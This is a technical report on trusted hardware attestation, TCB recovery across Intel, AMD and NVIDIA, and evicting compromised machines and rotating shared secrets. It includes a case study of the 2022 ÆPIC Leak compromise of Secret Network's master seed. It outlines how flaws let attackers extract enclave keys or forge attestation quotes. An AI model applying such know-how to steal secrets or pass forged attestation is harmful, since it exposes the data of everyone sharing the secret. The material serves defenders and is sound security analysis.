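# Evicting Compromised Machines and Rotating Shared Secrets After Flaws in Trusted Hardware

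## Trusted hardware, attestation and the secrets that a group of machines shares

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer, including the people who operate it. The isolated program is called an enclave. Cloud customers use TEEs to run sensitive work on machines they do not own. Some distributed systems also use them to decide which machines may join. Each candidate must present evidence of the software it runs before it receives the keys that the group shares. This process depends on sound hardware, and researchers keep finding flaws in it. Operators then have to remove machines, replace keys and decide what to do about data that members encrypted under the old ones.

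Intel's SGX isolates single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate whole virtual machines. This report calls both kinds of isolated environment "enclaves". The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry body of chip vendors, cloud providers and software developers. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), which it published, defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) as one where outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. The definition requires only "a level of assurance" of each property. The Consortium aims to make attacks by the machine's owner uneconomic, but does not promise to make them impossible.

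On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can read all of their memory. Under AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, a separate processor on the same chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it directly into the memory controller. Data leaves the chip only in encrypted form, and the hypervisor never holds the key. Hardware checks also detect when the hypervisor swaps, replays or remaps pages of memory. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, so the hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off.

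Users of such a machine must still trust AMD's manufacturing and key management, the firmware of the security processor, the company with physical possession of the running machine, and their own code, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, microcode, firmware and software that must be sound for the guarantees to hold. Vendors do not promise to stop attacks that use probes on the memory bus, and side channels (leaks through timing or shared caches) remain a risk. Asad and colleagues describe the arrangement as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. They also note that it failed on the first generation of SEV-SNP chips, when researchers chained firmware vulnerabilities to extract the seed behind the chip's signing keys, which allowed them to forge the chip's statements about what software it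 was running.

### Quotes, and how a verifier uses them

Attestation is the production of such statements. A quote, by the definition in *PRA-TLS* (2026), is signed evidence containing the identity and the measurement of an enclave, where a measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, go through the fields of an Intel TDX quote, of which these matter most for admission:

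- hashes of the virtual machine's initial state, and further registers for the components that it loads later;
- a hash of the Intel module that manages the isolated virtual machines;
- a security version number, which gives the patch level of the TCB;
- 64 bytes of "report data", which the virtual machine fills in itself.

An Intel enclave on the same machine signs the quote with an attestation key. A second Intel enclave certifies that key with another key, which it derives from the chip's secrets and current patch level. Intel issues a certificate for this second key, so anyone who holds Intel's root certificate can check the signatures from the quote back to Intel.

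The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for the parties. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, call the machine under examination the attester, the party that checks its evidence the verifier, and the party that acts on the result the relying party. One of their examples is the protection of a machine-learning model: a server releases the model's decryption key to a device only after the device has passed attestation. In a group of machines, an existing member often plays both verifier and relying party. With the delivery of a secret added to the Consortium's outline of the exchange, admission runs like this:

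1. The verifier sends the candidate a fresh random number.
2. The candidate's enclave generates a key pair, puts a hash of the public key and the random number into the report data, and asks the hardware for a quote.
3. The verifier follows the signatures back to the vendor, checks the random number to rule out an old quote, and compares the measurements with a list of approved software and the version number with the lowest patch level it accepts.
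4. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts the secret to the enclave's public key and sends it. The candidate's operator can carry the message but cannot open it.

The measurement in a valid quote identifies the software but does not show that it is safe, so a quote for a backdoored program is as valid as any other. A quote also describes the machine at only one moment. As Rezabek and colleagues stress, it contains no evidence of where the machine is, and therefore none of who can reach it with a probe.

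A flaw in the hardware itself is worse, because it opens two routes to the secret. An attacker may read the secret out of a genuine member's enclave, or may extract an attestation key, sign a quote for an enclave that does not exist, pass all four steps and receive the secret outside any enclave. The vendor's remedy is TCB recovery, which patches the TCB and lets verifiers tell patched platforms from unpatched ones by their version numbers. This restores the verifier's ability to judge candidates, but it does not address secrets that the group handed out earlier.

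### One secret for every member

An enclave can store data without help from other machines by sealing it, which means encrypting it under a key that only the same enclave on the same processor can derive. If that processor is lost, the sealed data cannot be decrypted. A service that has to survive the loss of a machine therefore needs a key that other machines also hold.

Groups of machines usually share a group secret, a key that every admitted member has. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft's open-source system for running shared services on cloud machines that their users do not trust, works this way. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a network in which all trusted nodes hold the same two keys. One is the private key with which the service identifies itself to users, and the other is the ledger secret, which encrypts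 the private part of an append-only record of transactions. A new node receives them only after an existing node has verified its attestation.

Because the nodes share secrets, any of them can answer a read request, and a user whose node fails can try another. A network of n nodes keeps working through the crash of up to (n − 1)/2 of them, rounded down, so five nodes tolerate two failures. A crashed node rejoins with a new identity and catches up from the others instead of resuming from its own disk. Blockchains with private transactions have a stronger reason to share secrets, since every validating machine must decrypt the same transactions to agree on the result. Secret Network, for instance, derived its keys from a single seed that every node held.

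When machines share a secret, compromising any one of them exposes everything the secret protects. Adding machines therefore makes the service harder to interrupt but also makes the secret more likely to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine independently had a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. The chance of losing the secret that year would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent, for a group of five machines and about 63 per cent for a group of a hundred.

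Assuming that machines are compromised independently is also too optimistic, because a flaw in a processor model affects every machine of that model at once. Buying from several vendors does not help by itself, because a mixed fleet that shares one secret is exposed to the flaws of every vendor in it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *TeeDAO* that if each TEE stores the same plaintext secret, compromising any one of them reveals it, even if the others are secure. They instead split the secret among the machines, so that compromising one is not enough to reveal it, but this requires more computation and coordination.

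### Past data and future data

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of protection for a group with a compromised member. Forward secrecy keeps past data secret even if a member is compromised later. Post-compromise security makes future data secret again after the compromise has ended and the keys have changed. The IETF's *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, which describes a standard for encrypted group messaging, lists them as separate guarantees.

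A short history shows which data each one covers. A storage service has encrypted everything since last year under a group secret K1.

1. Join: in January a new machine passes attestation and receives K1.
2. Compromise: in March an attacker exploits a hardware flaw and reads K1 out of the machine's enclave.
3. Eviction: in June the vendor discloses the flaw, and the group removes the machine, so that it receives no further secrets.
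4. Rotation: in July the remaining members replace K1 with a new secret, K2, for all future data.

The attacker can also get the ciphertext, a realistic assumption because these systems store it on public ledgers or on disks outside the enclave.

| When members encrypted the data | Key | Can the attacker read it? | Property that covers this data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the join | K1 | Yes | Forward secrecy, which this group lacks |
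| From join to compromise | K1 | Yes | Forward secrecy, which this group lacks |
| From compromise to eviction | K1 | Yes | Neither, while the attacker is inside |
| From eviction to rotation | K1 | Yes | Neither, as the key has not changed |
| After rotation | K2 | No | Post-compromise security |

The last row holds only if K2 is fresh and the attacker has no other way in, such as a second vulnerable member. If members compute K2 from K1, or send it encrypted under K1, the attacker gets it too. Rotating the key in April, before the eviction, would have helped only if the attacker had already lost access to the machine, because the group would still have sent the new key to that machine. Similarly, in the MLS architecture, a compromised member can restore secrecy against an eavesdropper by cleaning up and changing keys, but the other members have to remove it if the attacker is active.

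Forward secrecy would have had to be in place before March. In MLS, each sender uses a one-way function to derive a new secret for every message and deletes the old key after use. Nobody can compute the previous secret from the current one, so a thief who steals the keys in March gets no older ones. This guarantee depends on deletion, so the MLS architecture recommends evicting members who stay idle for too long, because they may still hold old keys.

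This method suits messaging because a recipient needs each key only briefly. A storage service, however, has to keep reading old files. If its members delete an old key, they lose the data encrypted under it unless they have first re-encrypted that data under another key. Many groups therefore keep every old key when they rotate, and a new member who receives all the keys can decrypt the group's past data.

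Projects that build on TEEs often use "forward secrecy" for both properties. A project that promises forward secrecy may therefore mean only that an evicted machine cannot read new data, which is post-compromise security. This report uses the two terms as defined above, whatever wording a project uses.

### Master keys, data keys and the five actions

Most large systems protect bulk data with envelope encryption, in which data keys encrypt the data and a master key, the secret the system guards most closely, encrypts ("wraps") the data keys. For example, to store three one-terabyte files, a program generates a random 32-byte key for each file, encrypts the file with it, wraps the three data keys under master key M1, and stores each wrapped key next to its file. To read a file, the program asks the holder of M1 to unwrap that file's key, then decrypts the file locally. Google Cloud's *Envelope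 encryption* describes this pattern, with the master key never leaving Google's key management service.

When M2 replaces M1, the owner can re-encrypt the files, which means decrypting all three terabytes and encrypting them again under new data keys. Alternatively, the owner can re-wrap the three short data keys by unwrapping them and wrapping them under M2, which takes a moment and leaves the files untouched. Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* describes services that re-wrap automatically once a new master key version appears. But re-wrapping keeps the same data keys, so it does not protect against an attacker who has already unwrapped one, or who holds M1 and a copy of the old wrapped keys.

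People often speak of "rotating the keys" as if it were the whole response to a compromise. It is one of five actions, and each leaves something undone:

1. Stop admitting. Verifiers raise the patch level they accept, so no new vulnerable machine gets in. Machines already inside keep their secrets.
2. Evict. The group removes the suspect machines and sends them nothing further. They can still read whatever the group goes on encrypting under the old key.
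3. Rotate. The remaining members adopt a new secret for future data. Old data stays under the old key.
4. Re-encrypt or re-wrap. Members move existing data, or only its data keys, to the new secret.
5. Destroy. Members delete the old keys and the old ciphertext, including backups.

A group needs to evict compromised machines before it rotates the shared secret, because otherwise those machines receive the new one. It also needs to re-encrypt its data under the new key before it destroys the old one, or it loses the data.

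Cloud providers warn that the third step, rotation, does little on its own. Google Cloud's *Key rotation* says that rotating a key creates a new version but neither re-encrypts data nor disables the old version. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, part of the manual for Amazon's key management service, warns that rotation will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key. If misuse is suspected, Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* says to rotate the key, decrypt the data with the old version, encrypt it with the new one, and then disable the old version or schedule its destruction.

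Google recommends rotating keys on a regular schedule. AWS advises against routine rotation unless regulations or contracts require it, arguing that rotation adds no security because the service keeps all old key material for decryption. AWS can take that view because its master keys do not leave the service unencrypted. The case for rotating a group secret is stronger, because the secret sits in the memory of every member, and any member's processor may turn out to be flawed.

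None of the five actions affects copies that someone else has made. The operator of an evicted machine, or whoever broke into it, may keep K1, any data they decrypted with it, and any ciphertext they downloaded. Re-encryption replaces only the group's copy of a file. It helps against an attacker who took the key but has not yet downloaded the files, provided the group destroys the old ciphertext before the attacker downloads it. After a disclosure, operators often cannot tell which kind of attacker they face, or whether there was one at all.

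Leaked signing keys are easier to deal with than leaked decryption keys. Once every user rejects a leaked signing key, the thief can no longer use it to impersonate the service, but a leaked decryption key can decrypt old ciphertext for as long as a copy exists.

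## How vendors mark vulnerable platforms as out of date

To stop admitting vulnerable machines, a group must use data from the processor vendor to judge the patch levels in the machines' quotes. Intel runs its TCB recoveries on a published calendar with a fixed set of status values. AMD and NVIDIA leave more of the judgement to the verifier.

### The steps of an Intel recovery

Intel numbers its recoveries and tries to hold two a year, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX servers. A recovery goes like this:

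1. Intel publishes a security advisory, normally once a fix is ready. The fix may be new processor microcode, new firmware or a new version of the module that manages isolated virtual machines.
2. Intel raises the security version number of the component that it fixed.
3. Intel signs new TCB information. For each processor family, this file lists combinations of version numbers and gives each combination a status.
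4. Owners install the fix. They then fetch a new certificate for each machine's certification key, which changes with the patch level.
5. Verifiers download the new TCB information and judge quotes by it.

A security version number, which is distinct from an ordinary release number, represents a component's "security worthiness", according to Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. Intel may raise it when a release fixes a security problem, and the processor then will not load microcode with a lower number than the one it is running. A platform's security version numbers together make up its TCB level. Intel also gives each recovery a counter, so a verifier can check how recent the TCB information it has is.

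A verifier compares seventeen numbers for an SGX platform with those for levels in Intel's list. Sixteen describe components such as microcode and firmware, and the last describes the Intel enclave that certifies attestation keys. The platform reaches a level if each of its numbers is at least as large as the level's corresponding number. The verifier works down from the highest level and gives the platform the status of the first level it reaches.

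One low number is therefore enough to make a machine that looks patched fail attestation. *TCB_OUT_OF_DATE despite TCB recovery*, by CLauverjat, describes a Dell server that kept failing attestation after its operators followed Intel's procedure for two flaws of 2022. The operating system had loaded microcode revision 0x37b, which was newer than the 0x375 that Intel required. But the machine's certificate listed 11 for the certifying enclave, where the newest level required 13. It also listed 4 for the first component, and an Intel moderator said the latest value was 7. The moderator suggested checking the microcode that the BIOS loads at startup, which has a separate version number from the copy the operating system loads later.

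The disruption in step 4 depends on the component. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, a table of processors and advisories, sorts fixes by what the owner has to do. Attestation reflects some microcode fixes only if the BIOS loads them, so the owner must update the BIOS and restart the machine. Other microcode can be loaded at runtime, but the owner must still shut down every SGX enclave before attestation reflects the fix. The owner can replace the TDX module while virtual machines are running if the hypervisor supports it, and otherwise has to restart.

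Intel (2021) explains in a white paper why enclaves must be removed from memory after a microcode update. An enclave that started before the update may rely on secrets that the processor created under the old microcode. Intel therefore makes quotes show the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine started. Once the enclave memory is empty, system software can run the EUPDATESVN instruction, which raises the reported version and generates new internal keys. A group member that does this loses the group secret from memory and must unseal it or get it from another member, so a group should not update all its machines at once. Virtual machines that keep running when the TDX module is replaced pose a similar problem, since they ran under the vulnerable module. Intel's verification library returns a separate result for them, which advises the owner to relaunch them.

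### What a verifier sees

The comparison ends in one of these values:

| Status | Meaning | Who can improve it |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the required fixes and no known risky setting | Nobody needs to |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform has the fixes, but a known flaw also requires protective code inside the enclave | The enclave's developer |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform has the fixes, but a risky setting may be on, such as hyper-threading | The machine's owner |
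| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the previous conditions apply | Both |
| OutOfDate | At least one component lacks a required fix | The machine's owner |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | A fix is missing and a risky setting may be on | The machine's owner |
| Revoked | Intel no longer considers platforms at this level trustworthy | The owner, if a newer level exists |

Attestation does not always report a fully patched machine as UpToDate. Intel explains in its notes on attestation that patched machines can differ in configuration, and some configurations are less secure than others. For some flaws, SWHardeningNeeded is the best available result, so a verifier that accepts only UpToDate would reject every affected machine, including the patched ones. A verifier that accepts SWHardeningNeeded must also check that the enclave contains the protective code, because Intel's data does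 not show this. To do so, it needs to know which builds of the program include the protection and check that the enclave's measurement matches one of them.

The result also depends on Intel's data and software being right. Intel acknowledged that after an update in mid-May 2025, its early data was "over-enforcing" one fix by requiring a BIOS update on some Ice Lake server chips where a runtime update was enough. Intel scheduled the correction for August. For two recoveries, Intel's verification library could also omit advisories from the list it returned with a status, although the status itself was correct. In August 2026, Intel (2026) published an advisory on the same library, which could return too little detail for customers to verify a platform's security, so verifiers need patches too.

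### ÆPIC Leak, August 2022

ÆPIC Leak is a flaw in Intel's Ice Lake and Alder Lake processors. When software read certain undefined registers of the interrupt controller, the processor returned stale data that had recently passed between two levels of its cache, including data from enclaves. The attack needed no side channel. *ÆPIC Leak*, the paper on the flaw, reports extracting AES, RSA, and SGX attestation keys from enclaves within a few seconds. Attackers could therefore steal a group secret from a member or obtain it with a forged quote.

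Pietro Borrello of Sapienza University of Rome and colleagues reported the flaw to Intel before publication. Intel released its advisory, *2022.2 IPU* (2022), on 9 August 2022. Intel rated the flaw as medium severity, 6.0 out of 10, and noted that an attacker needs privileged access to the machine. A machine's operator always has that access, so the rating understates the danger for systems that use enclaves to keep secrets from operators.

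Alongside the advisory, Intel released microcode and new versions of its SGX development kit that included the protective code. It also added the flaw to its attestation notes that month. An Ice Lake machine with the new microcode would get the status SWHardeningNeeded, or ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded if hyper-threading was on.

Intel's advisory, last revised on 19 October, still described the recovery as planned and gave no date for enforcement. Intel published its recovery plans for the fourth quarter on 4 November, 87 days after disclosure. During those 87 days, owners could patch their machines, but verifiers had no new TCB information they could use to reject unpatched ones.

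Intel had already delayed enforcement of its previous batch of fixes, as Sahira_Intel announced in *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*. Intel had planned to enforce them through its attestation service from 19 July 2022, but after feedback from partners and faults on some products, it aimed to do so by 18 April 2023 instead. Groups that could not wait had to use other means. Secret Network, for example, ejected vulnerable nodes and replaced its master seed.

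### Who decides whether an out-of-date machine is still acceptable

A grace period is the time between a vendor's disclosure of a flaw and the point at which verifiers reject machines without the fix. Intel's guide to grace periods describes how relying parties came to choose the length themselves, a decision Intel had previously made for them. Under the older SGX scheme, relying parties sent quotes to an Intel service, which returned a status. Clients were anonymous and often outside the relying party's control, and immediate enforcement could have cut off large numbers of them, so Intel delayed changing the status of unpatched machines. Some software vendors wanted a longer delay and others wanted none, but the service could apply only one policy to everyone.

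Under the current scheme, relying parties download Intel's signed data and verify quotes themselves, but Intel still influences the outcome by choosing which data they get by default. A verifier that asks for "early" data gets the new TCB information on the day of disclosure. One that states no preference gets "standard" data, which Intel now holds back for twelve months, up from about six to eight weeks. Scott_R_Intel explains that a verifier can also request the data for a particular recovery between the two.

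The default setting can lag a new recovery by a year. As of June 2026, Intel's table listed one recovery for that year, number 21, disclosed on 10 February. It applies only to TDX and uses a new TDX module to fix several out-of-bounds reads and writes. Standard data will not include it until 10 February 2027, so in December 2026 a verifier on the default setting still judges TDX machines by recovery 20, from August 2025. All else being equal, it returns the same status for machines with and without the February fixes.

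A relying party can also set its own grace period. It can keep using the old TCB information, which expires 30 days after download, and load the new file when its machines are ready. For a longer or more selective delay, it can write its own policy around Intel's verification library. The library returns the date and recovery counter for a platform's TCB level, so a relying party could admit ordinary clients on a level that is three months old but refuse machines on the same level that will hold a key. It can also choose to accept expired data.

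Long grace periods suit a service whose clients hold only their own data, since a client that patches late mostly endangers itself. When a group shares a secret, one unpatched member puts everyone's data at risk, and attackers can read about the flaw from the day of disclosure. Such groups have good reason to use early data when checking any machine that is to receive the secret, but they cannot always enforce it at once against existing members. For example, a five-node CCF network tolerates the loss of two nodes, so removing three vulnerable nodes together would stop the service. The operators would have to add patched replacements first and leave the vulnerable nodes in the group a little longer.

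Someone has to decide for each group whether to trust a machine. In a security review of TDX, Google notes that customers may delegate verification to a third party but remain responsible for the decision to trust. Verification is harder when the verifier is itself an enclave in the group, because it receives TCB information through the machine's operator. Intel's signature stops the operator from forging that information, but the operator can still supply an old file that is still valid, or standard data instead of early data. The enclave's code can prevent this by requiring a minimum recovery counter, which the group then has to raise after every disclosure. New TCB information also affects only machines that attest again, so the group has to ask existing members for fresh quotes.

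### Sealed data from before the update

Sealing keys depend on the version number too. An SGX enclave's request for a sealing key includes a version. The processor computes the key from secrets in the hardware, the enclave's identity and the requested version, and it rejects requests for any version newer than its own. An enclave therefore cannot get the key for a newer version until its machine is patched, and it can still get the keys for older versions afterward.

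An updated processor can still derive the sealing keys for its earlier versions. Without this rule, every update would make previously sealed data unreadable. Suppose an enclave sealed the group secret K1 in March, when its processor was at version 4, and in June the owner installs a fix that raises it to version 7. The enclave requests the version 4 key, decrypts the file, seals K1 again under the version 7 key and deletes the old file.

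The deletion removes only the copy that the enclave can reach. The March file may also exist in a backup or in a copy of the whole disk. An attacker who used the flaw to read the version 4 key before the update can open such a copy on any computer. If the owner never installs the fix, the enclave can still derive the key, and the attacker can still use the flaw to steal the key or the data it opens. The same is true if an operator manages to restore the old firmware.

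Sealing K1 again therefore gains little, since the old file contains the same secret. The update helps protect secrets that the group creates afterwards. If the members replace K1 with K2 in July, and each seals K2 under its version 7 key, the stolen version 4 key does not open the new files.

### Leaked attestation keys, factory resets and re-registration

A TCB recovery also addresses attestation keys stolen through a flaw that Intel can patch. A patched machine derives a new certification key and gets a new certificate, while the stolen key's certificate still has the old version numbers. Once verifiers use the new TCB information, they mark quotes signed with the stolen key as OutOfDate.

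An attacker who probes the memory bus can steal a key without such a flaw. The stolen key may belong to the newest TCB level, in which case verification gives forged quotes the same status as genuine ones. Installing updates does not change this until Intel runs another TCB recovery that affects the machine.

The owner of a Xeon server can also reset its SGX keys. The processors in the server share a set of platform keys, which they negotiate when the machine first starts. A factory reset from the BIOS menu discards these keys, and the processors negotiate new ones at the next start. The BIOS then writes the new keys to a file called the platform manifest, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them. The owner sends the manifest to Intel, which issues a certificate for the new keys.

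Intel also requires registration after someone adds or swaps a processor, after the flash memory with the platform keys loses its contents, and after any recovery that involves platform firmware other than the TDX module. Registration after a recovery normally keeps the existing platform keys, so sealed data survives, but a factory reset does not keep them. CLauverjat suspected a known bug in how the Dell server's processor generation restarts after a recovery but could not confirm it, and eventually fixed the server with a factory reset. The machine then came back as SWHardeningNeeded, as expected. The reset also destroyed its sealing keys, although the operators had sealed nothing important on it. A group whose members keep their only copies of a secret in sealed files would lose the secret if every member reset their machine.

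A reset gives the machine a new identity without cancelling the old one. The thief still has the old key, and its certificate remains valid until Intel adds it to a revocation list and verifiers download that list. Intel can revoke it only if somebody notices the theft. In one revocation notice, Intel asked verifiers to make sure their copy of the list dated from after a stated time, and invited anyone who suspected misuse of a genuine attestation key to report it.

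In the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asked which recovery steps Intel supports after such a leak and how soon verifiers would reject the stolen key. Elod pointed out that a thief could have extracted the key months before installation, for instance from a second-hand processor, and asked whether an owner could reset the machine, inspect it and lock it away before use. The post had no reply at the end of November 2025. The plan makes sense because a thief who lost physical access before the reset does not have the new key. But to keep out the old key, the group would also have to accept only machines listed by their new certificates, instead of any machine with a valid quote.

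### AMD and NVIDIA

Each AMD SEV-SNP chip signs its quotes with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which it derives from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware and microcode. AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of chip and version, so a chip with old firmware cannot produce a signature that matches the certificate for a newer version. The operator may have the chip report a lower version than it runs, which keeps quotes verifiable until the new certificates arrive. A quote can therefore understate the patch level but should not overstate it.

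AMD publishes no equivalent of Intel's status values, so each verifier has to read the advisories and set its own minimum version. The scheme also fails if an attacker extracts the seed from which the chip derives the keys for all versions. The attacker can then compute the keys for patched versions too, so a firmware update does not help.

For NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, a verifier checks a certificate chain from the individual GPU to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in it. The GPU also signs measurements of its firmware, which the verifier compares with reference values that NVIDIA signs for each firmware and driver release. An old release still matches its own reference values, so to exclude it the verifier has to require a newer release, or NVIDIA has to revoke the certificate used to sign the old values. A server with both a confidential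 processor and confidential GPUs needs separate checks for the processor and the GPUs, since the processor can be up to date when a GPU is not.

### Cases that a recovery does not cover

An UpToDate status does not show whether an attacker read the group secret before the owner installed the fix. A group that takes that status to mean the incident is over may leave its data exposed under the old key.

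Evidence stored before the recovery causes a related problem. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026), a workshop paper, proposes running automated audits of private source code inside an enclave, which then signs the result as a certificate that verifiers can check repeatedly without seeing the code. The certificate is only as trustworthy as the TCB that signed it. When a recovery leads the vendor to revoke that TCB version, the certificate fails verification, and its owner has to rerun the whole computation on a patched platform.

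Rerunning a scan of a short script is easy, but reissuing a certificate for the benchmark scores of a model's weights, another of Imamura's examples, means paying for the GPU time again. The paper uses a second kind of certificate to link source code to the program built from it. If a rebuild produces a program with a different measurement, the developer has to redeploy it everywhere. With a reproducible build, which always yields the same program from the same source, only the certificate needs replacing.

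A recovery also requires a fix, and Intel does not always issue one. Its table has a category for flaws with no planned mitigation. Intel also stops maintaining old processors in two stages. After the first date, Intel says, it no longer provides updates to the broad market but may offer extended servicing for a fee. After the second date, it stops assessing the product for vulnerabilities, and Intel says the product cannot get a positive attestation result from the next recovery onwards. Intel ties this rule to the newest data, so it reaches verifiers on the standard setting later.

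Intel leaves the defence against some attacks to software developers. In April 2026 researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google showed that a malicious cloud host could infer data from TDX virtual machines by watching how they use shared hardware such as caches. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responded that programs inside the virtual machine can prevent this if they follow its guidance on side channels. A verifier can check whether they do only by examining the code behind the measurement. Vendors also treat physical attacks as out of scope, including the memory-bus attacks researchers carried out in 2025. Without a fix there is no higher version number to require, so a machine under such an attack can keep returning UpToDate.

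## Secret Network in 2022: ejecting vulnerable nodes and replacing the master seed

Secret Network is a blockchain that encrypts the inputs, outputs and stored data of its contracts, the programs that run on the chain. Every node, a machine that keeps a full copy of the chain, runs the contracts inside an SGX enclave. All nodes hold the same keys, so when ÆPIC Leak became public in August 2022, a single node with a vulnerable processor was enough to expose the whole network's private data.

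### One seed for all the keys

The network's keys come from the consensus seed, a random 256-bit number. Secret Network explains in its documentation that the first node generated the seed inside its enclave when the network launched. The enclave then put the seed through a key derivation function, which computes new keys from one secret and always gives the same result for the same input. It did this four times, adding a different number to the end of the seed each time:

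| Number added | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seed exchange key | Sending the seed to new nodes |
| 2 | Transaction key | Encrypting the inputs and outputs of transactions |
| 3 | State key material | Deriving the keys for contracts' stored data |
| 4 | Callback secret | Signing calls from one contract to another |

The function also takes a second input, the salt, which is a public hash from the Bitcoin blockchain, according to Secret Network's *Key Derivation & Encryption Techniques*. Anyone who has the seed can therefore compute all the other keys.

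A new node receives the seed through the chain itself, in steps that Secret Network's *Full Node Boostrap* sets out:

1. The new node's enclave creates a key pair. The node posts a transaction with the public key, a random number and its attestation evidence.
2. The enclaves of the existing nodes check the evidence.
3. They combine the private seed exchange key with the new node's public key to get a shared secret. From this and the random number they derive an encryption key, and they encrypt the seed with it.
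4. The encrypted seed appears in the output of the transaction. The new node's enclave computes the same encryption key from its own private key and the network's public seed exchange key, decrypts the seed and seals it to disk.

An SGX developer can seal data to an enclave's exact code or to the developer's signature. In 2020 SCRT Labs, which develops the network, chose its signature, according to its post *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing*. This let a new version of the node software open the seed file that the previous version had sealed. If SCRT Labs had sealed the seed to the exact code, it would have had to write code to pass the seed from the old enclave to the new one at every upgrade, and a bug in that code could have stopped the network. But sealing to the signature also meant that any enclave signed by SCRT Labs could open a node's sealed seed if it ran on that node's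 processor.

### The attack on the seed

Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All* reports that token holders choose 50 validators to run the chain, but anyone can run an ordinary full node. To test the network, researchers from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign ran a full node on a machine with a vulnerable processor, received the sealed seed like any other node, and decrypted it.

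The *ÆPIC Leak* paper shows how an attacker can open such a file. The attacker interrupts the enclave while it is unsealing data, and the processor saves the enclave's registers to protected memory. The attacker then makes the operating system swap that memory out and back in. This moves its contents through the leaking part of the cache hierarchy, and the attacker pieces together the key from what leaks. In the paper's tests on a standard encryption library, recovering an AES key took 1.35 seconds on average and succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts. After a failure, the attacker can usually restart the enclave and try again.

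Andrew Miller, who led the research, told The Block (*Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability*, 2022) that his team had found "the master decryption key for the whole network". With it they could have decrypted every private transaction since the current chain began. According to Blockworks, the researchers worried most about mass surveillance of users' finances. They also worried that someone could trade ahead of other people's orders or steal digital assets that depend on private data, such as tokens containing authentication keys.

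Ordinary coins were safe from the attack because the seed does not reveal users' account keys. Guy Zyskind, chief executive of SCRT Labs, told The Block that the network relies on SGX for privacy, not correctness.

### From the report to the ejection

| Date | Event | Days since Intel's advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 | Intel publishes its advisory on ÆPIC Leak | 0 |
| 3 October 2022 | The researchers report the problem to SCRT Labs | 55 |
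| 4 October 2022 | SCRT Labs stops new registrations | 56 |
| 2 November 2022 | An upgrade ejects the vulnerable nodes | 85 |
| 29 November 2022 | SCRT Labs discloses the incident | 112 |
| 1 March 2023 | The network gets a new seed | 204 |

According to Secret Network (2022), SCRT Labs confirmed the exploit with the researchers and then invalidated the access keys that nodes used to register. The company could do this within a day because it controlled those keys, although anyone was supposed to be able to join the network. Vulnerable nodes that had already joined kept the seed for another 29 days while SCRT Labs worked with Intel and the researchers on a way to remove them.

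Removing the vulnerable nodes required an upgrade of every node, which the network decides by vote. Voting ran from 24 to 31 October, and 99.99 per cent of the votes were in favour. The proposal (Secret Network, 2022) listed three fixes, including "Fix node registration", but did not mention ÆPIC Leak. SCRT Labs, Intel and the researchers had agreed to delay disclosure so that nobody could use the flaw in the meantime. Most people who read the proposal therefore could not tell that they were voting on an ejection.

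On 2 November the chain stopped at a block fixed in advance. Operators had to install version 1.5, and the chain would start again once nodes with 67 per cent of the voting power were back. Secret Network expected this to take about half an hour. The new version ejected the vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets, and the nodes could rejoin only after patching all known vulnerabilities. Intel published its own recovery plans two days later.

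The deletion worked only on machines whose operators cooperated. The upgrade instructions had operators back up their validators first. For the next major change, in March 2023, Secret Network gave operators the exact command for copying the folder that holds the sealed secrets. On an unpatched processor, a malicious owner could still use ÆPIC Leak to open such a backup.

The stricter checks also caused trouble for honest operators. By 29 November, Intel's attestation responses included an advisory that the startup check in version 1.5.1 did not account for. Nodes on that version could no longer register, and SCRT Labs had to issue packages that skipped the check so existing nodes could restart.

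### Whether anyone else had the seed

SCRT Labs could examine who had received the seed, because every joining node posts details of its enclave to the chain. The company found that the flaw affected less than 5 per cent of the nodes that had ever joined. About 20 vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public, including all those the researchers used. SCRT Labs linked nearly all of the others to known participants with similar hardware, whom it considered harmless. It also judged offline attacks theoretically possible but not plausible, though it did not explain why. It concluded that it was "confident that no data leakage has occurred".

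This evidence makes a malicious leak unlikely. Someone who read about the flaw in August and then set up a vulnerable machine to steal the seed would be running one of those 20 or so, and SCRT Labs knew who ran most of them.

Knowing who owned the vulnerable machines does not rule out a leak of the seed. SCRT Labs identified "nearly all" of the machines, and a single unidentified one is enough for a leak. The count of 20 also leaves out vulnerable machines that joined before August. These already had the seed, so their owners could have used the flaw as soon as they read about it, without registering again. An intruder or a dishonest employee could have used a machine whose owner is known. The list of machines would be misleading if someone had registered a fake enclave with a stolen attestation key.

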